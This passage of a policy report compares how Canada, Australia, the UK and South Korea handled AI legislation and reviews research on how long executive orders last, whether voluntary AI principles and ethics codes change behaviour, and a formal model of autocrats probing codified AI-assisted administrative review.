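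Later that month the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government said it was still committed to legislation. By June, after a long dispute in the House of Lords over training AI on creative work, Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright. This change delayed the bill until the next session of Parliament.

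That session opened on 13 May 2026 with 37 bills, eight of them carried over from the previous session, according to *Knowledge Notes* (2026) from the law firm Osborne Clarke. None was an AI bill, an absence IAPP called conspicuous. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), says the government chose to deal with AI through reforms of particular sectors. The government's Regulating for Growth Bill would let companies test products, including AI tools, in supervised "sandboxes" with fewer rules. Industry groups welcomed this but complained that companies still lacked clarity, and others worried about weaker safeguards (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*).

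Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister in 2026, without a general election. In September, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked him to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government called a ban the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that British copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law, since a developer that copies work without a licence mainly risks a civil lawsuit (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

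Narayan gave a better argument in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little until it created factory inspectors in 1833, and concluded that expertise matters as much as legislation. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The comparison also supports the case for legislation, because the inspectors needed a law to enforce, and the AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no such law.

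The government's nearest substitute is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. The bill requires the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October ministers said they would consider also using it to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

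In September a parliamentary human-rights committee asked for a comprehensive AI law. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027, though he conceded that governments might have to act sooner. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good purposes. More than two years after Labour's promise, the government had neither published an AI bill nor set a date for one.

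### South Korea: a statute passed in a crisis

South Korea's science ministry published voluntary AI ethics standards in December 2020. They set out three basic principles (human dignity, the common good and technology that serves its purpose) and ten requirements, including safety, transparency and respect for diversity. Members of the National Assembly meanwhile introduced a series of AI bills, and in November 2024 the responsible committee merged 19 of them into the AI Basic Act.

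On 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which the assembly overturned within hours. The assembly impeached him on 14 December and passed the AI act on 26 December, with 260 of the 264 members present in favour. The next day it also impeached the acting president. His replacement, Choi Sang-mok, vetoed several other bills that winter but let the AI act become law in January 2025.

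The act promotes the industry as well as regulating it, with support for data centres, training data and small companies. Its main duties are these:

- Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label AI-generated content.
- Providers of high-impact AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage risks, arrange human supervision, keep records and be able to explain results as far as is technically possible.
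- Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order, must assess and reduce safety risks if the model meets further conditions.
- Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

Fines under South Korea's act are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with up to €35 million under the EU's AI Act. For most breaches of the high-impact rules, the ministry must first order a correction and can fine the company only if it disobeys. Civic groups complained that the South Korean act prohibits no uses of AI, and that it treats a hospital or employer that buys a system as a "user" with few duties. A rejected job applicant's protection would then depend on what the software company had done.

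Lee Jae-myung, whose party had opposed Yoon, won the June 2025 presidential election. He had promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and a member of his party had proposed delaying the act's regulatory duties by three years. Start-ups also wanted more time. In a survey by the industry group Startup Alliance shortly before the act took effect, nearly all of about 100 AI start-ups had no proper plan for complying.

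Lee's government kept the starting date of 22 January 2026 but announced that it would impose no fines until at least late January 2027 and would investigate only exceptional cases. Companies therefore had legal duties but little risk of punishment. The EU instead postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. A grace period keeps more of the law in place than a delay does, because companies have to start labelling and documenting immediately, but it gives companies that ignore the law the same freedom.

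### What explains the four outcomes

| | Canada | Australia | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the law on 20 January 2025 | Bill had just lapsed in committee | Proposal for consultation | Promise, no published bill | Passed |
| Change of power | Same party, new leader | Same party, new minister | New party in 2024, new leader in 2026 | New president from the rival party |
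| What followed | No revival; narrower bills | Shelved; narrower law planned | No bill | In force; fines postponed |

Elections explain little of what happened to these laws. South Korea kept its law after a rival party won the presidency, and in Britain the party that had campaigned for a law won but did not introduce one. Canadian and Australian voters re-elected the governments that had proposed the rules. Changes of minister within a party fit the dates better, since Solomon and Ayres were both less interested in broad regulation than their predecessors. But a prime minister who has already decided to change policy will often appoint a minister who agrees, so the appointments may have been a result of the change.

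All four governments gave economic reasons for their decisions, but these cannot explain the outcomes by themselves. The same governments were making similar arguments about growth in 2023 and 2024, when they still planned to legislate, and South Korea passed its act partly to help its industry. The evidence for an economic cause is clearest in Australia, where the government did roughly what the Productivity Commission had recommended four months earlier. Even there, ministers may have welcomed the report because it supported what they already wanted to do.

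Pressure from Washington could not have caused AIDA to lapse, because that happened two weeks before Trump took office. It may help explain why Carney did not revive the bill. In June 2025 he cancelled a tax on digital services to restart trade talks with the United States, so his government was willing to give up digital policy for trade, but there is no comparable public record about AIDA. The case is stronger for Britain, where the Guardian's report relies on people familiar with the decision. But ministers were also fighting over copyright at the time, and either problem could have delayed the bill. South Korea was just as exposed to American tariffs and still let its act take effect. This is only weak evidence against the pressure theory, because Lee would have had to persuade the assembly to suspend a statute, while Starmer could delay his bill by doing nothing.

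Parliamentary timing best explains why AIDA died and the Korean act survived. The Canadian committee had not finished its work when the session ended, whereas the Korean committee had finished before martial law, and both main parties supported the text. Timing does not explain the later inaction in Canada and the United Kingdom. Carney has had since May 2025 to introduce a new AIDA, and British governments, which control most of the parliamentary timetable, left an AI bill out of two successive legislative programmes. Because only one of the four countries passed a statute, it is also impossible to tell how much protection comes from passing a law and how much from the broad agreement that got it passed.

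In 2026, these governments faced a different kind of foreign pressure. After an American company's model broke into an Australian government portal, Albanese planned a national law. After a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department that he suspected AI tools had made possible, Burnham put an international agreement first. An incident can evidently prompt a government to act without determining what it does. Burnham's explanation can be tested. If the G20 agrees a compact in November 2027 and Britain then introduces a bill, he will have been right about the order of events. If no bill follows the compact, waiting for other countries was probably not the main obstacle.

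## How long executive orders and voluntary principles last, and whether they change behaviour

It is hard to tell from a few governments which reversals are typical. Political scientists have tracked thousands of executive orders, while other researchers have surveyed hundreds of voluntary AI programmes and tested whether a code of ethics changes software developers' decisions. Researchers know much more about how long orders last than about whether voluntary principles change behaviour.

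### How often presidents revoke orders

Most executive orders stay in force after the president who issued them leaves office. In *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (Good Authority, 2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee counted 4,244 orders from Harry Truman to Barack Obama, of which later presidents had reversed 508, or 12%. A change of party made little difference to the number reversed: presidents reversed an average of 7.8 orders a year after succeeding someone from the other party and 7.1 after succeeding someone from their own. Many orders are routine, so a new president has no reason to reverse them.

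Other counts are higher. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, and altered half of them in some way. The result depends heavily on how researchers treat the more than 360 orders that Ronald Reagan revoked on one day in 1986. Pfiffner and Lee cannot have included all of these, since no president in their list reversed more than 64. Reagan's White House described the cancelled orders as "obsolete or inactive", so many revocations do not change policy.

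### What predicts revocation

The best-known study of how long executive orders last is *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), by the political scientist Sharece Thrower. It examines orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The method estimates an order's hazard, which is roughly the chance that an order still in force at the start of a year will be revoked during that year. Thrower considered factors that are fixed when the president signs the order, such as whether the other party controls part of Congress, and factors that change over time, such as who is president.

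Thrower expected orders signed under divided government to last longer because a president who faces a hostile Congress has to compromise. *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes their durability to "higher quality and consensus". Thrower also expected orders based on a recent statute to last longer than those based on the president's general constitutional powers.

Her results supported both expectations. The effect sizes below come from anonymous study notes on Knowt, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, so they are less certain than the directions of the effects.

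| Trait of the order | Effect on the yearly risk of revocation |
|---|---|
| Signed under divided government | 20% lower |
| Based on recent statutory authority | 30% lower |
| Concerns foreign policy | 24% lower |
| The current president is from the opposing party | Higher |

These are relative effects. If an order otherwise had a 5% chance of revocation each year, a recent statute would cut that to 3.5%. Over ten years, the chance of revocation would fall from about 40% to 30%.

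The political scientists Lowande and Poznansky repeated the analysis in *Executive Action that Lasts* and found that its results depended heavily on the choice of control variables. Adding or dropping controls could make each main effect positive, negative or statistically insignificant. They also corrected errors in the data, including 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president, but this made little difference. The main effects weakened when they excluded Reagan's mass revocation, which supplied about 23% of all revocations in the original data. The result that held up best was that presidents revoke more orders when they disagree with the president who signed them.

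Lowande and Poznansky also explain an order's survival by what it does. A successor gains less by cancelling orders that immediately move, release or assign property, money or staff, because the results are hard to undo. Presidents have revoked 21% of these orders, compared with 30% of others. In 2015, for example, Obama ordered the recall of certain armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the military had given to local police. Trump's revocation of the order in 2017 had little practical effect because the police had already returned the equipment and the Defense Department had chosen to scrap most of it.

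A newer dataset covers 8,304 orders and presidential memoranda from 1945 to 2025. Laine's 2026 dissertation, *Left, Right, Left*, finds that the best predictors of a reversal are a policy's age, its visibility and whether presidents have reversed it before. Since 1995, presidents have increasingly used reversals to address questions of values and identity rather than practical problems.

### What these studies would have predicted for Biden's AI order

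Executive Order 14110 had one trait that Thrower associates with a long life: Republicans controlled the House of Representatives when Biden signed it. Most of its other traits suggested a short one. It dealt mainly with domestic policy, and its most important duty for companies rested on a statute from 1950. It was highly visible, and its equity provisions concerned the kind of issue on which presidents now tend to reverse their predecessors. Much of it required officials to write reports and guidance or set up advisory bodies, work that a later president can easily stop. Biden's successor also came from the other party.

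A statistical model would not have predicted the revocation of Biden's AI order with any confidence. In Lowande and Poznansky's data, the average order had about an 11% chance of revocation in the next presidential term, and a successor from the opposing party added about 4.5 percentage points. That suggests a chance of roughly one in six for an order like Biden's. But these figures describe average orders, and candidates don't campaign against most orders. The 2024 Republican platform promised to revoke Biden's, so anyone who had read the platform would have given a much higher figure once Trump won.

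Trump also signed his own Executive Order 13960, on federal agencies' use of AI, under divided government. It also concerned domestic policy, and a president from the other party took office weeks later, but Biden kept it. Its content probably explains the difference, since it set rules only for the government's own AI and had not become a campaign issue. Broad variables such as party control cannot capture this.

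### What 634 voluntary programmes had in common

No comparable record exists of how long voluntary principles last, partly because organisations can abandon them without announcing it. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, reports the largest survey, which instead describes what the programmes contained. It found 634 soft-law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them in the final three years of that period.

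Public bodies created 36% of the programmes. Alliances of governments, companies and non-profits created 21%, and alliances of companies and non-profits 12%. About 30% of the programmes, or roughly 190, had a publicly mentioned mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The researchers sorted these mechanisms by whether they relied on an organisation's own resources or on outsiders, and by whether they were tools, such as committees and indicators, or roles for particular people.

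The 30% figure probably overstates enforcement because it also counts implementation. A programme could qualify by describing an internal procedure with no consequence for anyone who ignored it. But some organisations may have had procedures they did not publish. The survey also gives a small group's principles the same weight as a government's, and it ends before NIST's framework and the company pledges to the White House. Above all, it records what the programmes promised, not whether anyone kept those promises.

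### Whether a code of ethics changes developers' decisions

A controlled experiment can test more directly whether principles change behaviour. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. They asked participants to imagine they had just joined a company as a lead developer, then gave them 11 dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online.

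The researchers randomly chose 78 participants to see the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computing. They told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could either copy confidential data to a personal drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 5 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to copy the data, as did 6 of the 56 who had not. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

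This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, such as a shift from 50% to about 75% choosing one action. The control group had also received a general reminder about ethics, so the experiment did not compare a detailed code with no guidance. And the participants faced no manager, deadline or risk of losing a job. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that several experiments in other fields have found fewer unethical decisions when people see a code, while others have found no effect.

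A more encouraging side result came from a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. None of the nineteen students who recognised the story was willing to write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing. The researchers suggest that connecting decisions to real consequences may work better than a code of ethics. But they had not randomly chosen which students knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

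Later studies describe what organisations do but do not test what changes their behaviour. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) draws on interviews with seven practitioners and a survey of 51, and concludes that organisations do not sufficiently build ethical guidelines into daily development. The sample is small, but the finding is consistent with the study of the 2023 White House pledges, in which companies could document only about half of what the researchers looked for.

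Developers now also write instructions for AI agents that write code. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) searched 40,079 files of such instructions from 8,893 software projects on GitHub and found 30 kinds of ethical consideration, written as concrete rules. These rules mainly concerned the people working on the software, whereas public principles mostly aim to protect users and society. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow the rules. An experiment would be easier than with human staff, because researchers can run the same agent on the same task many times, with and without a rule.

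### The case for and against voluntary principles

Supporters of soft law point out that legislatures are slow, whereas any organisation can write a set of principles, revise it when the technology changes and apply it across borders. Principles can also inform a later statute, as the EU's expert guidelines did the AI Act. Critics can reply that speed matters little if companies do not comply, and that easy revision also makes principles easy to weaken.

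The obvious weakness of voluntary principles is that they carry no penalty. Marchant, who favours soft law, concedes in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that such measures are "inherently imperfect" for this reason. He argues that someone other than a government can penalise those who ignore them. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals publish only scientists who show that they follow agreed standards. This works because scientists need those journals. An AI principle needs a similar gatekeeper, such as a large customer or an insurer, but most of the 634 programmes mentioned no enforcement mechanism.

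Vague terms also make a broken promise hard to prove. Defenders answer that general principles can cover unforeseen cases, and that professions such as medicine have long worked with them. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that the comparison fails because AI development lacked four things medicine has: a shared aim (helping the patient), a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can discipline those who violate them. The best reply is that medicine also had to build these institutions, and AI developers could do the same.

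Thilo Hagendorff adds in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) that most engineers have neither systematic training in ethics nor the power to raise concerns within their organisations. Engineers at Volkswagen objected to managers about the test-evading software but did not go to the authorities. They apparently already knew it was wrong, so a safe way to report it would have helped more than a clearer principle.

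Critics also fear that companies and governments use principles to avoid legislation. The record is mixed: the EU later legislated, while Canada and Australia dropped plans for broad binding rules and kept their voluntary texts. Those texts made it easier for ministers to say they had already acted, though they may not have caused the laws to fail.

### Whether rules should be easy to reverse

Voters who elect a government that promised a different AI policy can reasonably expect it to change the rules. Early rules also become outdated. For example, a developer with better methods can stay below the computing threshold in Biden's order while training a model as capable as those above it. Defenders of durable rules reply that a legislature can require regular reviews or let an agency update a threshold, as Biden's order did, without making the whole policy easy to cancel.

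The main argument that easily repealed policies are less likely to change behaviour is that companies hesitate to invest in complying with them. Suppose complying with a rule costs a company $1 million now, and ignoring it would cost $1.5 million in penalties once the rule takes effect. If the company is certain the rule will survive, it should comply. If it sees a 50% chance of repeal, the expected penalty falls to $750,000, and waiting is cheaper. An agency deciding whether to hire specialists faces a similar choice. When enough companies wait, few have anything to lose from repeal, which makes repeal more likely.

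This reasoning is plausible, but the cost of compliance matters as much as the chance of repeal. A company may test its models anyway because customers or other countries demand it, so it will lose little if one government reverses its policy. Some users of NIST's framework have kept using it even though the White House has ordered a revision.

Frequent reversals may also do political damage. In survey work, Laine finds that they reduce overall trust in the federal government, because people lose more trust when their side is defeated on a question of values than they gain from an equivalent victory. Someone who wants to correct a harmful policy could answer that leaving it in place also damages trust among the people it harms.

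An order that a successor can revoke may still have lasting political effects. *Persistent unilateral action* presents a formal model in which a sympathetic president's action strengthens a weak interest group, which can then defend the policy more effectively and soften the opposition. On this account, an AI order's effects could outlast its revocation if it left behind, say, auditors or researchers with a stake in continuing its work.

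### How a successor could exploit durable rules

In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) questions an assumption behind most arguments for durable rules, that a good system remains good when it passes to a new government. The paper considers governments that use AI to help make administrative decisions and surround it with checks, records and approval criteria so that officials can defend the results in court. A successor who wants to abuse power inherits those checks and can learn exactly what passes them.

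His model has three stages:

1. A government sets slow-changing safeguards, such as independent reviewers and routes of appeal.
2. Under pressure to save money or time, institutions decide how widely to use AI-assisted review (the scale, x) and how far to standardise its criteria (codification, s, from 0 to 1).
3. A new executive takes over. With probability δ, this executive is an autocrat who wants to weaken the limits on executive power.

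An agency that handles cases through AI can send uncertain ones to human reviewers, but it has a limited number of reviewers. As it handles more cases this way, it has to settle a larger share of them by fixed rules.

The autocrat can break the law openly, which succeeds with probability F₀. Better records reduce this probability because they make violations easier to detect and reverse. He can also look for actions in the grey area between clearly legal and clearly illegal. His officials draft a measure, see whether the review process passes or flags it, revise it and try again. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and failing the "alignment surface".

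Repeated attempts make it much more likely that a harmful draft will get through. Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of being harmful, passing and staying in force long enough to matter. If officials can make 50 attempts in one procedure, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With five such procedures, it is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If a trick that works in one agency also works in others, expanding to more agencies could be even more dangerous.

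For most of his results Peterson uses a simpler formula for the chance that covert abuse succeeds:

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs))

Here μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without standardised AI review, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit that review. Safeguards lower both. Because x and s are multiplied, wide use is most dangerous when the criteria are also uniform. The chance that either open or covert abuse succeeds is:

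F = 1 − (1 − F₀) exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs))

More codification therefore has two opposite effects. The table uses invented numbers that fit the model's assumptions: F₀ = 0.5(1 − s)², μ₀ = 0 and ηx = 0.5.

| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Covert abuse succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 12% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 31% | 33% |
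| 1 | 0% | 39% | 39% |

The first rules and records are very useful because they stop blatant abuse. Later ones prevent little more abuse but keep making the boundary easier to learn, so the total risk rises beyond a certain point (s ≈ 0.55 in this example).

Institutions in the model consider this danger. They choose x and s to maximise λG − C − δΩF, where G is the public benefit of the system, λ is the pressure to modernise, C is the cost and Ω is the loss if democratic controls fail. But when a budget crisis raises λ, they expand the system. If safeguards stay the same, the risk can rise to a level they would once have considered unacceptable. A later democratic government may repair only part of the system because rebuilding it is expensive.

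Peterson distinguishes auditability, which helps outsiders detect abuse, from standardisation, which helps insiders predict what will pass, and he does not conclude that governments should keep fewer records. He recommends limiting how many versions officials can submit, separating the people who evaluate a measure from those who carry it out, and making it quicker to challenge and reverse harmful decisions.

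Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which Peterson cites, shows how this could work on a small scale. Its questions and thresholds are public, so officials can work out which answers would lower a system's risk level. But publication also lets outsiders check those answers, and an independent reviewer could do so before the department deploys the system.

The model is not based on data, and part of its conclusion depends on assuming that codification makes harmful measures easier to pass. Clearer rules might instead shrink the grey area, leaving an autocrat fewer measures to try. Peterson acknowledges this and shows in an appendix that the danger can disappear if the grey area shrinks fast enough. He also expects the problem to be weaker where AI only advises officials or where officials cannot see detailed feedback from reviewers.

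Researchers could test his theory. It predicts that after a change of power, agencies with widely used, standardised AI review should take more contested actions that still pass every procedure. The difference should be largest where officials can revise and resubmit quickly. Researchers would need the agencies' internal drafts as well as their final decisions, because a public record of approved actions would not show how many attempts had failed.
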